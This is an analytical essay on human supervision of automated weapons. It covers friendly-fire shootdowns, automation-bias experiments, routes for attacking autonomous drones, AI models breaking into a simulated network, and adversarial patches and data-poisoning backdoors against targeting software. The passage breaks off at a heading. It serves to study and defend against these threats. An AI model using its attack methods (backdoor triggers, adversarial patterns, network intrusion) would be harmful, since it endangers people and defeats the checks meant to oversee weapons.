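The equipment on the Vincennes was also partly to blame. The display showed the aircraft's correct altitude as a number but left the crew to work out whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings as accidents caused partly by flaws in how military software is bought and developed. In the Patriot cases, the software itself produced the wrong conclusion.

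### The Gettysburg in 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024 (by the Navy's clock), the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for a group of American ships in the Red Sea. After a Houthi drone and missile attack, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

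Everyone involved had the latest encrypted mode of IFF, which tells friend from foe, and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions (Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, 2026). But Link 16 had been down for three hours that evening. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to one account cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working, and they believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

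The ship even had an automatic safeguard against this kind of mistake. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, from the naval blog Station HYPO, says the ship's missile system challenges every target before launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid friendly reply. If the IFF fails, the safeguard does not work, because the system receives no reply from a friendly jet, just as it would receive none from an enemy missile.

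A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and word spread that the ship might be firing at its own side. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The pilots had understood the problem within seconds, when they saw the missile turn towards them. A weapon firing six times a minute would have used up a dozen missiles in the first two minutes.

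The Gettysburg fired at only two Super Hornets, though it had also targeted a third. The published findings don't make clear why it held fire, but a weapon set to attack everything it classed as hostile might well have fired again. The human check failed twice in a minute, but the damage was still smaller than it could have been, which gives some support to Scharre's argument.

The investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent", but found that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises that there was too little joint training and too few subordinates willing to challenge a mistake forcefully. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Navy officials also told reporters that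 the IFF software problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the combat system.

### Kuwait in 2026

Far less is public about the worst recent case, in which Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones on the night of 1 March 2026, American time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced an investigation but did not identify the weapon or its level of automation. The loss of three aircraft suggests that whatever went wrong continued after the first shot, which is the pattern that worries Scharre. But a frightened crew can also repeat a mistake, so the number of aircraft lost doesn't by itself show that automation was to blame.

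Such mistakes also happen without an air-defence battery. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot survived. The Pentagon then announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

| Aircraft | What the crew or system thought it was | Part played by automation | Deaths |
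|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An attacking fighter | Small. The data were broadly right and people misread them | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Large. The software misclassified it and the crew accepted the result | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Very large. The track was false and the launcher fired automatically | 1 |
| F/A-18, 2024 | An anti-ship cruise missile | Moderate. Identification systems failed and the captain chose to fire | 0 |
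| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not disclosed in the first announcement | Unknown | 0 |

People study these cases because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often supervisors succeed. When a crew stops a mistaken shot, there is usually no wreckage and no long report about it.

### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, researchers can count successes as well as failures. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch instruments and respond to events. Half had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the researchers told these students that the instruments were always right.

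When the computer did not report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without a computer responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. Missing something because the machine did not report it is an error of omission. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it in about 65% of cases. Doing something wrong because the machine recommended it is an error of commission. The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission, but unlike the students, they had no reliable instrument to check.

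The students were not professionals and nobody's life depended on them, so the percentages don't carry over to a weapon's crew. A trained crew might do better, or it might do worse because it may have a commander who expects quick results and may face a real missile if the computer is right.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024 that came closer to the military problem. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first choice, some participants received advice, which they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. They wanted to know who would switch to follow the AI's advice.

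People's trust in AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are like the public, a short introductory course could make supervision worse by giving operators confidence in the machine before they learn how it fails. That fits Hawley's complaint that the Army trained Patriot crews just enough to follow the routine.

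Horowitz and Kahn surveyed ordinary citizens, so their results are better evidence of who trusts a machine than of whether a trained crew can overrule one in ten seconds.

### What a false display gives an intruder

Participants in all these experiments could in principle discover that the machine was wrong, but an intruder would try to prevent that. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and cannot see the target directly. Someone who can change the icons can therefore get a careful, honest operator to approve an attack on the wrong aircraft. In the April 2003 shootdown, a convincing false track led to a launch, though interference had created that track by accident.

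If crews treat a missing friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, anyone who can block the reply might make friendly aircraft look dangerous without adding anything to the screen. Both the Tornado and the Super Hornet looked hostile partly because an expected friendly reply did not arrive. Crews can't safely treat a missing reply as harmless either, because enemy missiles don't reply.

A simple calculation shows why a check that works against accidents may fail against an intruder:

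wrong attacks approved = wrong recommendations × share the supervisor fails to catch

An intruder can cause more wrong recommendations than accidents do and also make them harder for supervisors to catch. To take invented numbers, suppose accidents cause five wrong recommendations during a campaign and supervisors catch four, so one wrong attack goes ahead. If an intruder causes twenty and makes them so convincing that supervisors catch only two, eighteen wrong attacks go ahead. That is four times as many errors but eighteen times as many wrong attacks. A peacetime test of ordinary faults would measure only how well supervisors catch accidental errors.

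A supervisor is most useful when they have information from outside the weapon's own computers. Petrov had the ground radars. The Patriot crew might have had a better picture of the airspace if their communications equipment had arrived. On the Gettysburg, the pilots were right and the displays were wrong, but nobody acted quickly enough on what the pilots said. Since 2003, Patriot trainees have learned to query the system about how it classified a target. That should help with accidental errors, but an intruder who controls the system may also control the information it returns.

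Checking separate sources doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will catch an error. All of Ramos's sources agreed before the platoon fired on the wrong location. Checking also takes time. A crew that has ten seconds instead of a minute can't call anyone to check and has to rely on what is already on the screen, so a fast weapon makes a false display more useful to an enemy.

### The trial that is missing

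Disagreements about human control are mostly about how often a supervisor would catch a serious error in time. Nobody has published a good figure for modern weapons. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, who study training for air and missile defence, write that researchers have known about supervisory control since the 1960s but have left it "largely unaddressed" in their field. Most of the relevant work is about equipment design.

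A useful trial would put real crews through full-length shifts at realistic speed and plant errors among the genuine targets, both ordinary misclassifications and false displays like those an intruder might create. The testers would time each step from when the crew notices an error to when the halt takes effect. They would also count the real threats that crews wrongly refused to attack, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error. They would run the same targets through the software alone to find out whether the operator helps.

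If crews could catch nine in ten errors when their display was false and they had ten seconds to decide, the case for requiring human approval would be very strong. Advocates of speed would have to show that the delay does more harm than the errors. If crews caught only one in ten, approval would be mostly a formality, and limits on ammunition, area and operating time would matter much more because they don't depend on anyone noticing an error. The most likely result seems to be somewhere in between, and it would probably differ between a ship's gun and a drone.

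Such a trial would be expensive. As a rule of thumb, testers who see no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that crews miss fewer than one error in a hundred, they would need crews to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss, which would take 300 shifts at one error per shift. Planting ten per shift would save money, but the crews would soon learn to expect them, and Wolfe's volunteers showed that people are much better at finding things that turn up often.

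Armies would also have to count operators' performance when they test how well a weapon works. When Hawley's team took part in the 2006 Patriot trial, the Army's rules treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the weapon's performance. Testers had long assumed, without ever checking, that operators would make up for the software's known mistakes in classifying aircraft.

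## Does cutting the radio link make a weapon harder to attack?

An intruder usually needs a communications link to forge an approval or steer a drone away in flight, so some drone makers leave the link out. An enemy then has no control signal to jam and no channel for false orders, but the owners can't call the drone back either. Although the drone is more likely to complete its flight, an enemy could still send it to the wrong place by attacking other parts of the weapon, such as its computer, software or mission data.

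### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. One exploded near the station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. Two Russian exile outlets summarised it, Meduza in *NYT* (2026) and The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

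The drone was a Molniya, a Russian attack drone, in a version that Ukrainian investigators believe worked without a pilot. An operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to steer round a building near the station and never reached them.

Neither summary mentions hacking, and the operator had sent the drone to a civilian site. The lack of a radio link mattered only at the end of the flight, when a pilot watching the video might have turned the drone away from the building, perhaps with only seconds to do so. But a pilot determined to hit the propane tanks might have killed more people.

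Much of the technical account rests on what Ukrainian officials and experts told the newspaper.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| About six drones flew together and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian officials and experts, who examined wreckage |
| The fatal drone's computer was unencrypted and held terrain images and target-recognition code | Ukrainian officials and experts. The newspaper did not show this drone's wreckage |
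| Two other drones contained Nvidia computers | Reporters saw and photographed them |
| The computers were Nvidia's Jetson Orin model | Nvidia confirmed it from the photographs |

Radio silence suggests that no pilot was watching through the drone's camera. A silent drone could still have a receiver for a stop command, but a missing antenna makes that unlikely. A drone on a fibre-optic cable would also be silent and need no antenna, though neither summary mentions a cable. It is therefore plausible that nobody could control the drone, but Ukraine has an interest in the story being believed, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

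It is also unclear how experimental these drones were. Ukraine said Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the strike, Костенко (2026) reported in the Ukrainian news article *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Russia had begun using them there on a mass scale. Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister.

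### Seven ways to reach a weapon

Attackers can reach a weapon through equipment that stays on the ground. Removing the control link eliminates one route of attack but makes several others more important.

| Part | What an attacker could gain | Main defences | Effect of removing the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control link | Stop the weapon or give it orders | Encryption, signals that are hard to jam | Closes the route, but also ends recall |
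| Satellite navigation | Send the weapon to the wrong place | Encrypted signals, motion sensors, terrain images | No pilot can spot the error |
| Onboard computer | Change the targets or the boundary | Hardware that runs only approved software | Harder to reach in flight, but more software to attack |
| Supplier's code | A hidden flaw to use later | Inspection, trusted suppliers | The flaw is harder to notice in use |
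| Mission-planning and maintenance equipment | Change the orders before launch | Isolated computers, a second person's check | Nobody can correct the orders later |
| Software updates | Install hostile code | Updates that carry the maker's digital signature | No hostile update in flight, but no urgent repair |
| Captured hardware | Learn how the weapon navigates and picks targets | Encryption, automatic erasure | More secrets have to travel with the weapon |

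### The control link

When an attacker jams a drone's control link, the usual result is a lost drone. To take over the drone, the attacker has to send commands that its computer accepts as genuine, which is very difficult if the link uses strong encryption and the keys are secret. Takeover is more dangerous than jamming because the attacker could turn the weapon on its own side.

Removing the radio link helps mainly by defeating jamming, and its effect on wrong strikes is less clear. Suppose an army flies 10,000 missions with linked drones. Intruders take over 5 drones in flight, and altered or mistaken mission files misdirect another 10. Operators call off 8 of the misdirected drones but cannot stop the 5 hijacked ones, so 7 drones hit the wrong target. Without a link, intruders cannot take over any drones by radio, but operators cannot call off the misdirected ones, so all 10 hit the wrong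 target.

With these invented numbers, removing the link increases wrong strikes. It would reduce them only if takeovers outnumbered the misdirected drones that operators would have stopped. Heavy jamming can reverse the result. If operators can call off only 4 of the 10 misdirected drones, the linked drones make 11 wrong strikes, while the drones without a link still make 10. So a link is most useful where it is likely to work, and a drone that will spend its whole flight under heavy jamming loses little by not having one.

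### Satellite navigation

Many drones without a pilot still depend on a satellite receiver, which is separate from the control link. A spoofer that suddenly moved a drone's apparent position by three kilometres would be easy to detect, because no drone flies that fast. One that moved it by a metre every second would put the drone 1.8 km off course after half an hour, and the cheap motion sensors in a small drone drift too much to reveal the difference.

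The most famous spoofing claim concerns an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that Iran displayed largely intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. The method is possible in principle, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit, and Iran has not published conclusive evidence.

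A public experiment in June 2012 provides better evidence, though about a weaker target. Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals made the drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot flew it down towards the ground, and a safety pilot took over to prevent a crash. The drone used unencrypted civilian signals, so the experiment doesn't show that Iran could have done the same to an RQ-170, but it does show why a working control link is useful when the navigation is wrong.

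The Zaporizhzhia drone could apparently also stay on course by comparing its camera's view with images of the terrain stored in its computer. A false satellite signal does not affect that comparison. Fog, snow or fresh damage to the landscape might disrupt it, and so might an enemy who alters what the camera sees, though deceiving a camera is different from breaking into a computer.

### The computer, and what a wreck gives away

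An attacker who controlled the onboard computer could change almost anything about the mission, but gaining that control remotely usually takes several steps. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how researchers hacked a Jeep in 2015. They first entered through a component connected to the internet, then moved from it to the internal network that controlled the brakes and engine. The best security argument for leaving out the radio link is that a similar attack would fail at the first step against a drone with no connected component.

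Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a French military academy report saying that weapons offer attackers few points of access and use unusual technology, which has sometimes made them harder to attack. The Molniya's computer is unusual for a weapon, but it is a Jetson Orin, which Nvidia sells for robots and computer vision at a few hundred dollars. An attacker can buy one, study it and practise on it. A drone without a radio link may also carry more complicated software than one that just relays pictures to a pilot, because it has to recognise targets itself.

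Some of the Russian Molniya drones failed to explode and came down largely intact. Because their data was unencrypted, Ukrainian experts could reportedly view the terrain images and work out what kinds of target the drones attacked. Ukraine could use this information to decide which routes to defend and which objects to hide. But nobody could use it to take over other Molniyas in flight, because these drones have no receiver that would accept an attacker's commands.

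Encryption would have helped, but it is awkward to use on a drone that works alone. The drone's computer has to decrypt its own software to fly, so the key must be on board at some point. Engineers can put the key in a tamper-resistant chip, or load it just before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. A drone without a link also has to carry all the software it needs over enemy territory, where some drones will eventually land unexploded, whereas a drone with a link could leave its most sensitive software on a computer at base.

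### Tampering before launch

According to the Pentagon's testing office, as cited by GAO, any exchange of information gives an attacker a potential way in. Even a weapon that never connects to the internet may receive files from a USB stick or a compact disc.

Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, is the standard example of malware that can reach computers with no internet connection. It could spread on USB sticks, and it showed the plant's operators normal readings while it made the centrifuges spin out of control. A drone with no radio link is open to the same kind of attack through the laptop that loads its maps and target area. An intruder on that laptop could move the boundary of the target area before launch, and the drone would then use the altered boundary. A pilot flying by video might notice that the drone was heading for a village, but the operators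 of a drone with no radio link would have to catch the change before launch.

A supplier can also introduce flaws, deliberately or by accident. GAO notes that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. Vignard adds that militaries often have to secure civilian components after the fact because they were not designed for war. Code hidden by a supplier might activate on a certain date or in a certain place, so it wouldn't need a radio signal.

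Buying parts through intermediaries makes such tampering easier. Nvidia denies selling the Jetson Orin in Russia, but says resellers offer it widely and that it can't track each one. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) presents this as a problem for governments trying to keep technology from their adversaries, but the buyer also can't be sure who handled the parts on the way. In 2024 Hezbollah discovered that Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in thousands of its pagers. There is less public evidence of such tampering with weapons. Olejnik quotes a US Defense Science Board report on "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks" through malicious parts or code, but nobody has confirmed them.

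Updates fix known flaws but can also introduce new ones. A digital signature, which only the maker's secret key can produce, lets the weapon's computer reject updates from anyone else, but an intruder who steals the key can sign hostile code. Delay is the more common danger. GAO points out that when a company announces a fix for a commercial component, attackers learn where to look on every machine that still lacks it. In mid-May 2017, hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a fix had been available since March. Armed forces have good reasons to update even more slowly, because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile can kill people. A weapon with no link can be updated only before launch or after it returns.

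### What security audits have found

In 2014 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, reviewed American weapons and concluded that nearly all of those tested were significantly vulnerable to cyber-attack, as Vignard recounts. According to a summary by the security news site OODA Loop (2018), a GAO review that year reported that from 2012 to 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found flaws that could defeat the mission in nearly all the weapons under development. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In many cases the people responsible for a system didn't know that testers had broken in.

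GAO blamed the Pentagon's past focus as much as the technology. The Pentagon had concentrated on protecting its office networks and had only recently made weapon security a priority, although computers ran nearly every weapon function, from a pilot's oxygen supply to missile interception. The National Security Agency (NSA), which employs many of the government's best hackers, was not responsible for checking most weapon designs for flaws, though it would give advice if asked.

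One weapon did much better. The journalist Lygaas reported that testers found it kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not insiders. A weapon with no radio link should also do well against remote users, since it gives them so few ways to attack it, but it may also be vulnerable to someone working for the enemy who has access to the hangar or the planning room.

These results don't show how often an enemy could take over a weapon in battle, because a flaw that is serious on a test bench may be out of reach in combat. But the tests also had limits that hid problems, and GAO thought the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably only a fraction of the total. The review is now eight years old, and programmes have had time to improve.

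Later public evidence is patchy, partly because governments classify their findings. Olejnik describes a Pentagon briefing, declassified in 2021, that reported cybersecurity risks in a missile warning system, a tactical radio, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. The details remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an enemy could have used the flaws or whether the repairs worked.

A more detailed recent case is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), a network that shares data among soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, assessed the prototype that Anduril, Palantir and others were building in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025. He rated it "very high risk" and warned that an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*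 (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Any authorised user could open all the data and applications, and the system kept no record of what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still had to assess.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor described the memo as part of finding and fixing weaknesses, which is a fair point about a prototype.

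The Army has since expanded the system. Officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) say that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that Army Cyber Command has tested the network's defences. Those measures address several of Chiulli's complaints, though the Army has published no comparable list of the flaws that remain. Commanders also want speed, and one leader quoted in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly.

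Soldiers have used NGC2, which is a network rather than a weapon, in live artillery exercises. A drone flying with no radio link could still attack the wrong place if it got its coordinates from a network like NGC2 that an intruder had altered.

### How to tell that a silent weapon is compromised

Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was working correctly and that nobody had tampered with it. A link provides some evidence, such as the weapon's position, its video and reports on its software. An intruder might falsify all of these, as Stuxnet falsified equipment readings at Natanz, but the false data would have to match what radars and other aircraft could detect. Without a link, operators may learn of a problem only when a weapon fails to return or hits something it shouldn't.

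Odd behaviour is also a less reliable warning than it used to be. AI systems sometimes solve problems in ways that surprise their designers, and militaries may want them to. Vignard argues that operators who get used to surprises lose one of the signs that might reveal a fault or an intrusion. A weapon that turns unexpectedly may have found a clever way round an air-defence battery, or it may be acting on a false position.

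The longer a weapon stays deployed, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw and use it. Vignard cites Heartbleed, a flaw that was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and a 2016 estimate that such flaws lasted ten months on average before someone found and repaired them. Vignard therefore asks whether the owners of a long-endurance weapon could repair it remotely, recall it or at least make it shut down safely.

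Operators can't recall or repair a silent weapon while it is on patrol. Suppose a navy keeps 20 silent underwater drones on 60-day patrols, with departures spread evenly. If engineers discover a serious flaw today and know how to fix it, the average drone still won't be back for 30 days, and the last will take 60. That adds up to 600 drone-days of exposure. The problem is much smaller for an attack drone that flies for half an hour, because engineers can repair the rest of the stock before the next launch. A timer that disables the weapon would shorten the exposure, but it has to work even if an intruder has altered the main computer.

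When a weapon returns, technicians can compare its software with the original and look for changes. One-way drones such as the Molniya destroy most of that evidence when they work as intended, and those that fail usually land on the enemy's side. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian investigators could examine the wreckage, while the Russian unit that launched the drone may have known only that it hadn't come back.

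Uncertainty of this kind can take weapons out of use even when nobody has attacked them. Vignard suggests that if an autonomous weapon struck its own troops, a military might ground every weapon of that type while it worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human mistake or an enemy. If the weapon had no radio link and left no wreck, the investigation could take a long time. An enemy might gain more from the grounding than from the original strike.

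### AI hackers and the equipment on the ground

Attackers now have help from AI that did not exist when GAO wrote its review. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

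The new network, Zero Energy, represents an invented company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weak route for the models to find, but this one did not. The models had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, and the testers told them nothing about how.

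| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. An attacker who can only reuse published techniques will struggle with unfamiliar military software, so these abilities matter for attacks on weapons.

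*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, one Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that should have been closed to them. The models had no passwords, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports AISI's statement that they in effect started with a foothold inside the network.

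Other conditions may have led the test to understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in than a real company's would. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might improve it. The models succeeded in all twelve runs, which is convincing evidence for this one network but weak evidence for a different one.

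A company network is a much easier target for such a model than a drone in flight. The model needs a connection, and a drone with no radio link doesn't provide one. Companies also use standard Windows software, which is far better documented than the code in most weapons. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, so a drone on a half-hour flight would have landed or exploded long before the model finished. The difference is smaller for a weapon that stays in contact for days, or for a captured computer that an enemy can study for as long as it likes.

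Tests on real products suggest that a target's difficulty still affects how often an AI model can attack it successfully. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes giving the model attack tasks on real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones. A well-protected weapon might belong in the top category, but a cheap drone with an unencrypted computer almost certainly doesn't.

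OpenAI restricts who may use these abilities, and AISI's result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI counts a model as a "Critical" cyber risk if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and AISI says its test supports that rating. A hostile government might steal such a model, build its own, or wait for one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can remove its safeguards. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this might not hold for the most recent advances.

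The most exposed targets are therefore the ordinary computers in the offices of drone makers and their suppliers, and on the networks where soldiers plan missions. These computers resemble Zero Energy much more than a Molniya does. GAO's two-person team needed only a day to take control of a weak system, so AI may change little for such systems. It could have a larger effect on systems that used to be safe because few people had the skill and patience to attack them. A typical successful run costs $168, so an attacker could afford to try hundreds of suppliers.

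Defenders can use the same tools. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machines competed to find flaws in software and repair them within seconds. The Pentagon later hired the winning team to search military programs. Today's models should be much better at this, and an army that uses them before launch could remove many of the flaws an enemy would look for. But defenders have to install each repair on every weapon that needs it, and they can't update a weapon that has already launched without a radio link.

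## Can an enemy fool the targeting software without breaking in?

An enemy could still choose what a weapon's camera films even if engineers repaired every flaw in the weapon's code. Researchers have repeatedly shown that small or strange changes to a picture can fool recognition software. It is much less certain that the same tricks work outdoors against a weapon.

### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. For each label, such as "tank" or "lorry", the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the label with the highest score. A neural network repeats the multiplying and adding through many layers, with extra steps in between that let it respond to shapes, but it also ends with a score for each label. The decision boundary between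 two labels is the set of pictures that score the same for both.

Small changes can move a picture across that boundary because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a classifier subtracts the lorry score from the tank score and outputs "tank" if the result is above zero. A picture of a lorry has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and its result is −1. Each pixel's brightness is multiplied by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 in calculating the result. Someone who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the rest by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0002, but together they add 2, which raises the result to +1. The classifier now outputs "tank", although most people would see no difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the result by about 0.02.

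The standard formula for an adversarial input describes this search:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker looks for the change no larger than ε that makes the answer most wrong.

Someone with a printed sheet can't adjust every pixel in a drone's video, but can change a small area as much as they like. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give a version for such patches:

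δ* = the δ that minimises E[L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y)] + λ·TV(δ)

Now δ is the patch, and A pastes it into picture x after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. L measures how confidently the software still detects the object, and E is the average over many pictures. The last term penalises abrupt changes of colour, and λ sets how heavily. The attacker wants one fairly smooth patch that hides the object as well as possible on average.

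The 2015 experiment with static and wavy lines, by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, exposed a related weakness. A classifier divides all possible pictures, even meaningless ones, into regions, one for each label, so a picture of static can lie deep inside the region for some animal.

### Four ways to mislead a weapon

| Route | Example | Access the enemy needs | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
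| Decoys and camouflage | An inflatable tank, or netting over a real one | None, beyond a rough idea of what the weapon looks for | In the field, at any time |
| Adversarial patterns | A printed sheet on a lorry's roof | The software, or a similar model to practise on | Designed beforehand, displayed during an attack |
| Data poisoning with a hidden trigger | Mislabelled training pictures that share a small mark | The training data, or people who handle it | Before delivery, with the mark appearing later in battle |
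| Provoking a predictable response | Luring a drone within reach of a net | Knowledge of how the weapon reacts | In use, after the enemy has watched or captured one |

An enemy can use camouflage without knowing anything about the targeting software. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles, then tested it on photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and other covers. Its accuracy score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. The types included the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, and an army that confused them in battle could fire on its own side.

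Poisoning the software's training data is harder to arrange but also harder to discover. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign detector partly on images of stop signs that had a small sticker and were labeled as speed-limit signs. The detector read ordinary signs about as well as an untampered one, but misread more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. A tester who didn't use the sticker would have found nothing wrong. For a weapon, a similar trigger might be a roof marking that makes the software ignore a tank or attack an ambulance.

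Small collections of training pictures are the easiest to poison, and military ones are often small. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied how a port could recognise explosive drone boats, and found only 261 pictures of such boats to train on, all from public web pages and videos. An enemy who planted 13 of them would have controlled 5% of the examples. But there is no public case of a weapon whose training pictures were poisoned, and DARPA says researchers have usually tested such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

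*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration of a provoked response. Some drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the video and flying so that the box stays the same size. *FlyTrap* used umbrellas printed with patterns that made the tracking software draw a smaller box. A smaller box normally means that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer.

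When the researchers had full knowledge of the software, their best patterns worked every time, although they carried the drone by hand for safety. They then flew three commercial drones whose software they didn't know, ten times each. In six flights, the umbrella drew one drone from 12 metres away to within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun. The other two drones, which were lighter and started about 2 metres away, crashed in six and eight flights. Only one pattern, which looked roughly like a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. These were consumer products, but a weapon that steers by the size of the box drawn around its target could have the same weakness.

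### From the laboratory to the field

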